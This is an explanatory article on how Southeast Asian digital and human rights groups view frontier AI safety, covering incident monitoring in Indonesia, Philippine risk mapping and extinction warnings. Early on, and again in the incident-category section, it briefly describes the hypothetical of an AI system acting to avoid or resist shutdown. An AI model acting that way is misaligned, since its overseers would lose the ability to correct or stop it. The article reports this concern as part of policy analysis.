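# How Southeast Asian rights groups view frontier AI safety agendas

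## Frontier AI safety and the rights groups of Southeast Asia

Frontier AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent disasters that the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time might cause, or help someone cause, including human extinction. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. Human rights and digital rights groups in Southeast Asia mostly came to AI through their work on police cameras, internet censorship and the handling of personal data. People in the field and these rights groups now both use the term "AI safety", but they often mean different things by it.

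A central concern of the frontier agenda is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Developers train modern models on examples and feedback rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Proponents of the agenda argue that this training may leave a model with aims somewhat different from those its developers intended. In a weak system this is a minor problem, because people notice it and retrain the system. A system that can plan, write software and act on the internet by itself could be harder to fix, because it might act to avoid a shutdown that would keep it from reaching almost any goal it had. AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control could lead to human extinction.

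In frontier AI safety, "safety" means preventing a catastrophe, while rights groups usually use the word to mean protecting people from harm that AI does to them now, such as a wrongful arrest after a bad face match. Rights groups also describe a harm as the violation of a recognised right, which a duty-bearer, normally a state or a company, must prevent or remedy. Nobody can file a complaint about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the frontier agenda relies on other tools, such as tests before a model's release and agreements between governments. The two agendas overlap on some issues, such as AI weapons.

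The phrase "AI safety" can mislead readers of regional documents. EngageMedia's *Can't live with it, can't live without it?* (2020), by the Kuala Lumpur researcher Jun-E Tan, uses the phrase but does not discuss runaway machines. Tan wrote that well-known cases of "AI safety and harms" had not yet surfaced in Southeast Asia, so she used cases from abroad as a warning. Her main example was India's digital welfare system, where power cuts, bad connections and unexplained rejections kept poor people from their benefits, and errors led to deaths from starvation.

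### The one-sentence statement of 2023

Philosophers and computer scientists had discussed AI and extinction for years, but the wide public debate began on 30 May 2023. That day the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The AI extinction statement made news because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

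The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. A preamble, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a short text might open up discussion. The statement is a single sentence, so it names no law, agency or deadline. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called for early guardrails and institutions, and for an international effort equal to the one against nuclear war. He also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and the release called it crucial to deal with harm that people around the world already feel.

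The people who signed the statement warning of extinction included the people building the systems. The press release lists many notable signatories but names nobody from Southeast Asia, though the full list was longer. Its only evidence about public opinion is a poll of Americans. Governments then took up the subject at a series of international AI summits, and ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental body, has since moved to create an AI Safety Network. Even so, *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way*, a report by the American think tank Brookings, describes a discussion that the United States, Europe and China still dominate.

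### The groups

The main rights groups in this debate all started with issues other than AI. EngageMedia began in 2005 with a plan to build an open-source platform for social issue films from the Asia-Pacific. It grew into a digital rights nonprofit with staff in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Australia, Bangladesh and India. In 2015 it helped organise a regional digital rights conference in Manila that drew over 600 people, as Citizen Lab noted in *EngageMedia and partners organize RightsCon Southeast Asia*.

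One of its partners there was the Foundation for Media Alternatives (FMA), a Manila organisation founded in 1987. FMA first gave media support to a television public affairs programme, and in the late 1990s it helped Philippine charities and people's organisations start using email and the web. By 2010 it was running surveys and publishing policy papers on privacy. Its programmes now cover privacy and data protection, internet rights, and gender and technology.

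Emilie Palamy Pradichit founded the Manushya Foundation, a feminist organisation, in 2017. It supports local communities and women human rights defenders across Asia and aims to put them at the centre of decisions that affect them. ESCR-Net, an international network for economic and social rights, places it in Thailand in its profile *Manushya Foundation*.

FORUM-ASIA, the Asian Forum for Human Rights and Development, is a network founded in 1991 with its secretariat in Bangkok. At one count, it had 85 member organisations in 23 countries. Its older work is general human rights advocacy, including before the United Nations and ASEAN's human rights commission.

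Journalists set up Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ) in response to the country's political crisis of 1998, according to the group's *About CIJ*. It works in Kuala Lumpur as a watchdog for media freedom and free expression, and campaigns for changes in the law.

### An AI agenda before the extinction debate

EngageMedia took up AI in 2019, four years before the statement. That year's Coconet II, a week-long camp for digital rights activists, included several sessions on AI and data privacy. Tan attended, and reported in EngageMedia's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* that activists in the region were concerned about AI but had "little understanding" of it. In one session, people handed out candy under skewed rules to see how biased data and biased algorithms make each other worse. Another group mapped AI projects in six Asian countries. Tan and a colleague ran a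 session on stories. Activists tended to cite Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches people to control their thoughts. She suggested Kafka's *The Trial* as a closer match for many uses of AI. Its hero is accused on the basis of records he can never find, in a system where his thoughts are irrelevant.

Three articles followed. EngageMedia's *Human Rights Concerns on Artificial Intelligence in Southeast Asia* (2019) set out the concerns Tan considered particular to the region. Governments might use AI against their critics, a real concern in a region where the monitoring group Civicus rated no country's civic freedoms better than "obstructed". Local data was scarce, so systems trained on American or British data would fit badly. Tan noted that in some Asian countries exclusion from datasets was a bigger concern than misuse of data, the reverse of the usual Western privacy argument. Automation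 also threatened jobs, and she cited a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate about half of work activities in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Finally, the region had little say. Tan found no Southeast Asian entries in an overview of 32 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and advocacy groups.

Tan was not against the technology. In her article on economic and social rights, she weighed the harm of using AI badly against the harm of not using it at all, and gave examples of its benefits, including a Singaporean system for diagnosing chronic wounds. The last article, which EngageMedia (2020) published that March, dealt with deliberate abuse. Tan identified three "imminent threats": mass surveillance by governments, the targeting of voters with personalised political advertising, and disinformation written or faked with AI. Her surveillance data covered seven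 Southeast Asian countries, all of which had bought Chinese equipment, and some American equipment as well. She expected the technology to keep improving, and wanted activists to follow it closely and press technology companies to answer for its misuse.

The future harms on the agenda were stronger versions of abuses that people in the region already knew. None of the three articles discusses extinction or loss of control.

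The larger product of this work was EngageMedia's report *AI Governance in Southeast Asia* (2021), for which Tan interviewed AI experts and academics. Its guiding question was how civil society could take part in AI governance or otherwise "safeguard AI safety and security". EngageMedia explained the thinking in The Jakarta Post's *Rules for AI use needed in Southeast Asia’s smart cities* (2022), arguing that officials should first ask whether a system's intended users need or want it. It said lawmakers should then decide what AI may and may not do, with civil society helping to identify the risks.

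Tan reports in New Mandala's *What does the US-China AI rivalry mean for Southeast Asia?* that some of the interviewees thought talk of national sovereignty was a distraction. They said data protection law in the region was weak or missing, so local firms would exploit people's data even if the foreign ones left. In their view, people needed domestic regulation that did not depend on the goodwill of whoever owned the technology.

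EngageMedia made a similar complaint about the ethical guidelines for AI that companies and others were publishing. Its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia*, summarizes a series of posts arguing that the guidelines had little substance, were likely to serve as "window dressing", and drew attention away from legal regulation. Critics elsewhere later said much the same of extinction warnings (the distraction charge) and of safety summits and voluntary pledges (the legitimation charge). In Southeast Asia, this suspicion predates the frontier safety agenda and was first directed at AI ethics.

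Another early campaign came closer to the question of control. In July 2019 civil society groups met in Bangkok to launch the regional arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. According to The Diplomat's *Weaponized AI in Southeast Asia* (2019), their main concern was the ethical danger of taking people out of lethal decisions. They feared that commanders would hand control to machines, not that machines would escape it. Still, they demanded an outright ban years before campaigners sought one for frontier AI.

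This evidence shows that at least one regional organisation, with a small circle of activists around it, had a worked-out position on AI well before 2023. Tan counted 48 members in the online channel that continued the camp's discussions. A video from the project reached a bigger audience at a forum in Myanmar in February 2020, which more than 350 people attended, according to EngageMedia's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Southeast Asia*. But one researcher did most of the writing, so her articles can't easily be read as the platform of a movement.

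### Silence, and who is speaking

Tan wrote before the statement existed, so could not have responded to it. Most regional documents on AI never mention extinction, and this silence is harder to interpret in those written after the statement. A meeting in Kuala Lumpur in August 2025 is typical. CIJ and EngageMedia convened it with Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation to discuss AI governance in Indonesia and Malaysia. Rochmah (2025), in *DRAPAC25*, lists six recommendations from civil society, including disclosure when AI is in use, human oversight of decisions, an independent supervisory body, and a way for people to seek redress. Two years after the statement, the list mentions neither extinction nor frontier models as a category.

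That does not amount to a rejection. Officials from both governments were in the room, so it made sense to raise what their ministries could change. The participants may have thought extinction far-fetched, but they may equally have thought it a serious matter for Washington and Beijing, or never have discussed it. Groups with limited money and staff have to choose their subjects, so silence across many documents is decent evidence about their priorities, though we can infer little from it about what anyone believes.

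Southeast Asia also has no single civil society that could hold the belief. In the ranking of governments' readiness for AI that Tan used in 2020, Singapore came first in the world and Timor-Leste, with under a third of its population online, came 173rd. Of the five groups, FORUM-ASIA comes closest to being a common platform, but its membership extends well beyond Southeast Asia.

For these reasons, it matters who is speaking. A statement by a regional group such as FMA or CIJ is direct evidence of only that group's position. International groups' regional staff may know the region as well as anybody, but they speak for a worldwide organisation. Amnesty International, for example, has had a regional office in Bangkok since 2016, according to Amnesty International Thailand's *Who is Amnesty?*. Global South coalitions join organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America behind a common text.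 A Southeast Asian group that signs agrees with the text, but it may have had no part in drafting it, and the issue may be a minor one for the group.

Individuals from the region can be the most informative sources but also the least representative. Tan was an independent researcher when she wrote for EngageMedia and later became a senior research associate at the Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia, according to the Carnegie Endowment's page *Jun-E Tan*. Her account of the 2019 camp includes a notice that its views are not necessarily those of EngageMedia or the camp's community.

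The categories also mix within a single event. Rochmah attributes the six recommendations from Kuala Lumpur to civil society organisations. The article's separate points on data protection and data centres' water use during droughts came from civil society, international organisations and AI experts together, and there is no way to tell who contributed what.

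## What local groups record as AI harm: Indonesia and the Philippines

A group's recommendations to ministers show only some of its concerns, but EngageMedia and FMA have also listed AI harms. EngageMedia has compiled reports of AI incidents in Indonesia from 2022 onwards, covering harm that had reportedly already happened. In 2026, FMA asked Philippine civil society groups to map the risks in their own fields and judge how likely and how severe each one was. Catastrophic harm from AI could therefore have come up either as a reported incident or as a feared risk.

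### EngageMedia's count of incidents

EngageMedia collected public complaints by searching social media, including X and TikTok, and newspapers such as Tempo and Kompas, and it also took reports from third parties, according to its *2022-2024 Media Monitoring*. An incident qualified if it was of public interest, AI had at least partly caused it, and it had harmed individuals, small groups or small businesses. The harm could be financial, physical or psychological, a loss of rights, or even "cultural and moral degradation". EngageMedia now calls the entries "alleged incidents" because a news story or social media post rarely shows what part the software played.

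The search found 29 incidents from 2022 to 2024. EngageMedia sorted them under six headings by their potential effect on people's rights, and an incident could appear under more than one. It put eleven under autonomy and reputation, ten under income or business, nine under human rights and civil liberties, nine under society and culture, and three under mental health. The sixth heading was physical impact. In one case, a Telegram channel called Rahasia Mantan, "Ex's Secrets", advertised fake nude pictures of women and underage girls, made from ordinary photos. In another, the police's automatic ticketing system fined a driver for an offence committed by someone using a copy of his number plate on a different car. Ride-hailing drivers complained that they had to work more than twelve hours a day to reach the level at which the app would send them enough customers.

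*2025 is Indonesia's year of AI-ing dangerously* (Desyana and Nasution, 2025) counted 74 incidents in 2025. It also reports 8 incidents before the government issued its 2023 circular on AI ethics and 96 after it, totals that seem to clash with the earlier brief. The Indonesian original, *Pemantauan Media 2025* (Desyana and Nasution, 2025), makes clear that the 96 include the 74 from 2025. Subtracting those 74 from the combined total of 104 leaves 30 incidents for 2022 to 2024, one more than in the brief.

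| Period | Earlier brief | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 6 | 8 |
| 2024 | 23 | 22 |
| 2022 to 2024 together | 29 | 30 |
| 2025 | not yet complete | 74 |
| All four years | | 104 |

Desyana and Nasution say they fixed some shortcomings in the earlier categories but don't list the cases they added or moved. The gap is too small to affect any conclusion.

The later report also grades each incident on a three-step scale, which Desyana and Nasution adapted to Indonesia from scales by the OECD and researchers at MIT. The steps are "AI Incident", "Serious AI Incident" and "AI Disaster", with separate thresholds for each kind of harm. For health, the first step means minor to moderate injury, the second means a death or serious injury, and the third ranges from a small health crisis to mass casualties. For personal finances, a loss of up to 50 million rupiah is an incident and a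 loss of 500 million, about US$30,000, is a disaster. A large enough fraud against one person could therefore count as an AI disaster, which matters when interpreting the 13 disasters in the four-year record.

### What the count can and cannot show

The number of incidents EngageMedia found rose from 22 in 2024 to 74 in 2025, which Desyana and Nasution describe as a "substantial and accelerating increase". But the number of reports depends on how many people use AI, how interested journalists are in it, and how hard the monitors look, and there is no figure for AI use in Indonesia to compare the incidents with. EngageMedia also published its brief on the earlier years while it was already monitoring 2025, so it may have gathered some of the older cases in retrospect, when they were harder to find. The scope has also widened, with environmental complaints appearing for the first time in 2025.

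The report's claim that the harm has become more severe is weaker. Serious incidents rose from 7 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but the total number of recorded cases grew almost as fast, from 22 to 74. Disasters rose only from 5 to 6, so their share of cases fell from 23% to 8%. Together, the two categories made up 49% of cases in 2025, down slightly from 55% in 2024.

The data on timing have a similar problem. In 2025, 67 of the 74 incidents happened after the technology's public release. (The English edition swaps the labels in this table, but the Indonesian edition has them right.) Desyana and Nasution conclude that testing before release is "fundamentally inadequate". They may be right, but the press doesn't report faults that developers catch in testing, so a search of press and social media would find mostly failures after release even if testing were excellent.

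The count may also be far too low. Victims often know which product hurt them but not which system or company was behind it. Keyword searches miss cases because people use many words for AI. Companies and government offices also disclose little about the tools they use.

The record is much better evidence of particular harms and what happens afterwards. The Indonesian police were involved in six incidents in 2025, all about automatic traffic tickets. Ten cases had led to some official response, though in two of those someone had only reported the matter to the authorities. Three ended in arrests, all for fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) of public figures.

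Indonesia's suspension of WorldApp was the clearest case of government intervention. The app, which offered people money for scans of their irises, belongs to an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who signed the extinction statement. Desyana and Nasution consider the offer unethical because, in their account, the company obtained consent by deception. They treat the case as a violation of privacy and do not connect it to the wider debate about OpenAI.

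Tempo and journalists in 11 countries revealed that First Wap, a Jakarta company that supplies software for locating people through their phones, had tracked about 14,000 numbers around the world. EngageMedia's *2025 is Indonesia’s Year of AI-ing Dangerously*, a post launching the report, recounts that the Indonesian targets included musicians, academics, entrepreneurs and a Tempo journalist, and that Tempo concluded some were frequent critics of the government. Targets abroad included the Italian journalist Gianluigi Nuzzi. EngageMedia ranks the case among those with heavy losses.

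Whether First Wap belongs in a count of AI incidents is debatable. EngageMedia describes its subject as "AI and other new technologies", and its account of First Wap covers spyware and location tracking, not the behaviour of an AI model. The record also includes a competition case over Google Play's billing system. This breadth makes sense for a rights group, since a person under surveillance has the same complaint whether or not the software learns from data, but it makes the totals a poor measure of AI incidents.

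The law explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. Desyana and Nasution write that Indonesia has general protections for privacy and private communication but too little specific regulation of mass spyware, so the spyware often operates in "grey areas". First Wap had its office in the capital, but that alone gave its targets no remedy.

These groups do not always want more law, either. Indonesia's law on electronic information lets prosecutors act against false or indecent content, and Desyana and Nasution complain that officials use it against government critics. In one case the state's response to AI content was itself the abuse, when police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology over an AI image of figures resembling President Prabowo Subianto and his predecessor, Joko Widodo, kissing. Desyana and Nasution would rather officials held platforms accountable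 through transparent procedures that put victims first.

### Disaster without loss of control

The top level of EngageMedia's scale includes catastrophes such as mass casualties nationwide, irreversible damage to infrastructure across the country, and the collapse of democratic institutions with a "takeover of power by technology-enabled authoritarianism". The last of these is a form of catastrophic misuse that some frontier safety researchers also worry about.

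Loss of control has no category of its own. The incident types include accuracy, discrimination, employment and surveillance, and the list of technologies includes robots and "intelligent agents". An uncontrolled system that caused mass deaths would be recorded as an AI disaster because of the deaths. A system that resisted a shutdown but hurt nobody would not be recorded, since an incident requires a victim who suffered a loss.

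So the lack of a loss-of-control category is better evidence of priorities than the lack of recorded incidents, which means little. Desyana and Nasution chose their headings from international scales that they were free to adapt, and did not include one for loss of control.

Companies that build frontier models do appear in the record, but for more ordinary faults. Google was involved in seven of the 2025 incidents, the most of any company. Meta's assistant, running on its Llama 4 model, gave out private individuals' phone numbers as the customer service lines of telecom companies, and the victims had no effective way to get redress. This counts as a breach of privacy in a rights record, but a frontier safety test would probably not flag it because it reveals no dangerous ability.

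### FMA's map of risks in the Philippines

The Foundation for Media Alternatives (FMA) asked people directly about AI risks. It held its first workshop with Fair Transition Lab on 28 July 2026. FMA's *Who Bears the Cost?* names the lab as a partner but does not describe it. Participants came from universities, civil society, the media, legal practice, digital rights groups and the outsourcing industry. A second workshop on 23 September added participants from the environment, health and creative sectors. FMA published the results on 30 October as *Mapping the Impacts of AI in the Philippines: A Civil Society Risk-Mapping Report*.

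*A civil society map of AI risks in the Philippines* (2026), by the community of the news site anoni.net, describes how participants mapped these risks. They split into groups by sector and discussed how AI affects their field, who gains and who loses, what incidents they had seen, and which existing laws might help. Each group then placed its risks on a matrix of likelihood and severity, with those rated high on both in the top tier.

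The ratings are the judgments of the people in each group, so a "high" from the labour group may not mean the same as a "high" from the environment group. FMA does not give the number of participants or organisations. It states that the risk section reflects only the participants' views, not any institution's position, and that the recommendations are not a consensus of every organisation that took part. The map is therefore good evidence of what a fairly wide range of Philippine activists and professionals brought up when FMA asked them, but not of how common those views are or how FMA itself would rank the risks.

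Work was the most widespread concern. Participants reported job losses and "labour intensification", meaning more and faster work for the same pay. Much of the concern was about outsourcing, the industry that runs call centres and back offices for foreign companies. Quality-assurance specialists at one operation had lost their jobs to automation. Another company had dismissed an estimated 1,500 people, reportedly in connection with AI that handled surveys or monitoring. Content moderators at a large platform feared that their decisions were being used to train the system that would replace them.

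Other evidence makes these accounts plausible, though they come from participants and the 1,500 is an estimate. The International Monetary Fund's *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025) identifies outsourcing as the sector with the highest proportion of jobs at risk of displacement. An industry representative quoted by People Matters, a human resources publication, agreed that companies had already automated some jobs but said they had so far moved many of the affected staff into other roles. The same article describes a content writer who lost her job a month before it was due to become permanent.

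This kind of harm is hard to classify as present or future. OECD's *AI threatens Filipino call centre jobs* (2024), a December entry in its monitor of AI news, treated the threat to the Philippines' 1.3 million call centre jobs as a plausible future harm because the article it drew on described no actual loss. Less than two years later, FMA's participants were describing dismissals. Rights groups evidently take future harms seriously when people can already see them coming, which complicates the distraction charge, since that charge contrasts present harms with future ones.

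The top tier also included gender-based violence that uses technology, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, surveillance of activists, disinformation, private companies' appropriation of public data, the environmental impact of data centres, and opaque or biased training data. EngageMedia would recognise most of these. Participants also listed benefits, including translation and the use of openly available information to document human rights violations.

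Members of the environment group disagreed about data centres. Some saw no need for the Philippines to compete with its neighbours on these terms. Others thought that transparent, publicly audited data centres could help the country industrialise. The issue had become more pressing that April, when the Philippine government joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. CEC Philippines' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) warned that the project, including a planned 1,620-hectare industrial zone, could displace farmers and Indigenous people, strain water and power supplies, and let foreign companies take much of the value.

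CEC Philippines, an environmental group, wants the country to industrialise under domestic control, so the split is partly about who would own and profit from the data centres. The opponents can point to Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, where residents reported more frequent droughts and water shortages after 18 data centres were built, according to EngageMedia. In 2024, homes there had running water for only a few hours a day, while the industrial complex had it around the clock. By 2032, the data centres may use 8% of the island's water supply.

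### Catastrophic risk, raised by others

The anoni.net summary mentions neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control among the risks on FMA's map. It focuses on the highest-rated risks, so neither was a leading concern, though a participant may have raised one that the group then rated low.

The method partly explains this. FMA asked people about effects on their own sector and about incidents they had seen, which could not include human extinction. The matrix also keeps risks with high severity but low likelihood out of the top tier, however many people they might kill. Because the severity scale ends at "high", mass dismissals and the death of everyone could receive the same severity score. Frontier safety advocates often argue instead that a large enough loss makes a risk a priority even when its probability is small.

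Other Filipinos were discussing catastrophic AI risk in 2026, but FMA's workshops still produced a map that put other concerns first. Safe AI Philippines, a local group that trains people for careers in AI safety, says one of its fellows got the term "catastrophic AI risk" into a House resolution for the first time. The claim comes from the group's own funding proposal on Manifund, *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub*. An undated petition, *Public Call on Ethics, Safety, and Governance of AI in the Philippines*, asks for a national database of risks, grouped as local and imminent, short to long term, and existential. It also asks for protection of children and the involvement of civil society, so concern about existential risk evidently did not exclude more immediate concerns.

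### Duties for the companies that build the models

FMA's recommendations are closer to the frontier agenda than its list of risks is. They place responsibility on the providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. A provider would have to create and register a local representative before operating in the Philippines, and the representative would bear the provider's legal obligations. Smaller businesses would have duties proportional to their size rather than an exemption.

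Someone in Manila who loses a job or a loan because of a model trained in California has little hope of suing its developer there. A local representative would give regulators somewhere to send orders and courts someone to summon. Participants considered the Data Privacy Act of 2012 of limited use for AI, and they left open how users could enforce their rights across borders.

*Regulating Risk*, also on FMA's website, takes the same approach. Menon, an intern at FMA, reviewed bills before the Philippine Congress for their effect on violence against women, and welcomed one that would make companies liable if they knowingly or negligently let criminals use their AI systems. She also praised two bills for addressing "potential safety threats", by which she mostly meant discrimination, privacy violations and deception.

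Frontier safety advocates also want duties to fall on developers, but on fewer of them and for a different purpose. They usually focus on models above a certain level of capability or training compute. They want the developer to test such a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, to protect it from theft, and to withhold it from release if the tests go badly. Governments have begun to take up the issue. In September 2026, 20 governments and the European Union adopted "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*).

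Both lists include independent audits, but the auditors would look for different things. FMA wants companies to disclose where a product uses AI, keep records of AI-assisted decisions, and let artists withdraw their work from training data and receive compensation. It regards transparency as the condition for everything else, because people can't contest what they can't see. These measures help people who have been harmed prove it and obtain a remedy, but they would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer's control. A pre-release test for bioweapons knowledge would likewise do little for a call centre worker.

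Frontier proposals use computing power as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be. FMA instead suggests a surcharge on heavy use of computing power for AI, to pay for a welfare fund for workers whom existing protections don't cover.

Ideas from the frontier AI debate have already reached the Philippine legislature through the European Union's AI Act. Most of the House bills follow the Act, according to the Inquirer opinion article *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, including special rules for general-purpose models above thresholds such as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the total arithmetic used in training). The article objects that the Act was written for places that build frontier AI as well as use it, and that the Philippines would be regulating an industry it doesn't have.

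This is a fair objection to copying the thresholds, and it also applies, with less force, to FMA's plan. A local representative is useful because the developers are abroad, but the requirement is hard to enforce. A foreign company might decide that the Philippine market isn't worth the trouble, or offer its model over the internet and deny that it operates in the country. The example of First Wap in Indonesia also shows that an office within reach of the courts helps only if the law forbids what the company does.

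FMA compared seven House bills against nine criteria and found that their high-risk categories did not yet reflect the harms that participants had documented. FMA wants those categories to name systems that affect children and other vulnerable people, grade students or workers, reject applications for jobs, loans or services, or are used in healthcare. The bill discussed in *Policy Brief AI Regulation Act* (2026), from UP CIDS, a research centre at the University of the Philippines, also classifies systems by use. It presumes a system to be high-risk if it serves fields such as employment, education or elections. Under a rule like that, even the most capable model is high-risk only once someone puts it to such a use, whereas frontier safety advocates want models scrutinised before anyone uses them.

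FMA had also recommended a multi-agency task force on AI that could start work before Congress passed a law. By 3 November anoni.net had found no public response from the government agencies concerned, according to its Chinese version, *菲律賓公民社會的 AI 風險盤點* (2026). Nine days later President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed an order creating a National Artificial Intelligence Council, which is made up of several agencies and reports directly to him (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy*, 2026). The council resembles the task force FMA recommended, but FMA probably had little influence on it, because the planning department had unveiled a draft governance framework in April, before either workshop. FMA's participants had expected that framework to be too general to address the problems they raised.

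## Extinction warnings and the charge that they distract

The Philippine workshops and the Indonesian incident record dealt with other subjects, so they aren't evidence of how rights groups respond to an extinction warning. Direct responses from the region are hard to find. The clearest comes from Nina Sangma of the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, a network based in Thailand, who agrees with the warning.

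### An Indigenous rights advocate who shares the fear

In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, an essay for the American nonprofit Cultural Survival, Sangma refers to a statement on existential threats from AI and calls the signatories' fears "well founded". She ends by warning that AI will soon have us "outsmarted out of existence" if we are not vigilant.

Most of Sangma's essay is about abuses that have already happened or that she thinks are close. She links these by arguing that AI will carry on the prejudices of earlier technologies. Governments already use spyware such as Pegasus against journalists. In the Philippines, officials "red-tag" Indigenous activists by suggesting they have links to communists, and Sangma argues that online attacks often come before physical ones. She asks what will happen when AI picks out suspicious people from databases that already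 reflect such labels. She also expects generative AI to make hate speech and fake sexual images of women much cheaper to produce.

Sangma may be warning of dehumanisation rather than literal extinction. She writes of a future that may not need "humans and humanity", and later of losing our humanity in the rush for efficiency. She doesn't explain how a system would escape its developers' control, and she is unimpressed by current AI. Facebook once took down an image she had posted because someone in it wore a swastika, and she asks how software that can't recognise the intent behind a post could think critically. Her doubt is hard to reconcile with a warning that AI will outsmart us. She agrees with the signatories that the danger is serious, but she doesn't adopt their theory of how it would arise.

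She does not name the statement, either. She says it came out "last year" and that hundreds of AI experts, policy advisers, climate activists and scholars signed it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from 2023 fits best, since its signatories include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock. But Sangma also connects the statement she describes with accountability frameworks and global regulation, which that sentence doesn't mention. She may have added these herself, or she may have meant another text from 2023, such as the open letter that called for regulation and a pause in training the most powerful models.

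The essay is limited as evidence about Southeast Asia. Sangma is the network's communications programme coordinator, but she does not present the essay as the network's official position. The network's office is in Chiang Mai, according to Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact's *Asia Indigenous Observor* (2021), but its 46 members come from 14 countries across Asia, according to Transformative Pathways' *Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (AIPP)*. Sangma is Garo, a people of northeast India and Bangladesh, and many of her examples are Indian. Her Philippine material includes an interview with Mia Magdalena Fokno, a Kankanaey journalist and fact-checker in Baguio who won a court case against a man who had sexually harassed her online.

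### Other voices in the region

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, likened the release of AI to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs (The Star, *Releasing AI into the wild ‘like open-sourcing the Manhattan Project’*, 2023). She was describing a social danger, though the comparison sounds like an extinction warning. She said social media had weaponised fear, anger and hate, and the newer AI would lead to "weaponising intimacy". She spoke a few days before the one-sentence statement came out, so she was not responding to it.

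Ressa also signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a declaration published by The Elders, a group of former presidents and other public figures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who signed the 2023 statement, signed it too. The declaration says that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic, but it doesn't mention extinction. It gives similar space to surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use. It calls on governments to broaden the term "AI safety" to cover "social, political, and economic impact", which would add the rights groups' concerns to the frontier agenda without removing anything from it.

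A second prominent warning came on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a version of the institute's announcement, lists concerns that start with economic displacement and the loss of civil liberties and end with human extinction.

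Almost 65,000 people signed in the first month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and the institute's website later showed 134,015 signatures. Southeast Asians are almost certainly among the signatories, but neither the announcement nor the newsletter presents anyone from the region as a notable one. The accompanying poll covered only Americans. In Indonesia, The Jakarta Post ran an AFP news agency report, *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), which introduced the statement through signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon.

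The nearest example of an opinion article from the region rejecting extinction warnings is *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. It responds instead to the promise of Meta's chief executive to bring superintelligence to everybody. The article recalls how Facebook amplified hate speech in Myanmar and election disinformation in the Philippines, and raises questions about who will control the distribution of superintelligence and who will benefit. Someone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction could raise the same questions, so they don't amount to a rejection of extinction warnings.

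The direct responses found include one essay that endorses the fear of extinction and a declaration, with a Filipino signatory, that asks for a broader idea of safety, but no clear rejection. Other responses may well exist, particularly in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese or Filipino. This is too little evidence to show whether the region's rights groups accept or dismiss extinction warnings.

### The charge, premise by premise

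Sangma fits extinction and police surveillance into a single argument. Many critics in Europe and North America think the two compete. Their argument is the distraction charge, and it has four premises:

1. The attention and money available for AI's problems are limited.
2. Extinction warnings take a large share of both.
3. Present abuses therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. The future danger is too speculative to justify this.

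Limited resources were already part of the debate in 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published an article in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the article for the concern that misguided fears may divert resources in unproductive directions. People on either side of this argument can evidently agree on a text, since Crawford later signed the Elders' declaration alongside Bengio and Russell.

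AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group that works on Germany and Switzerland, among other places, offers a European comparison for the claim about shares. Its concerns resemble those of EngageMedia or FMA, though its circumstances differ. In its position paper from about 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" and that the schools of thought behind the extinction debate get outsized resources. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had directed to research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating them as categorically more important than present harm.

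According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make present, documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. For the charge that the danger is speculative, *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk "purely hypothetical".

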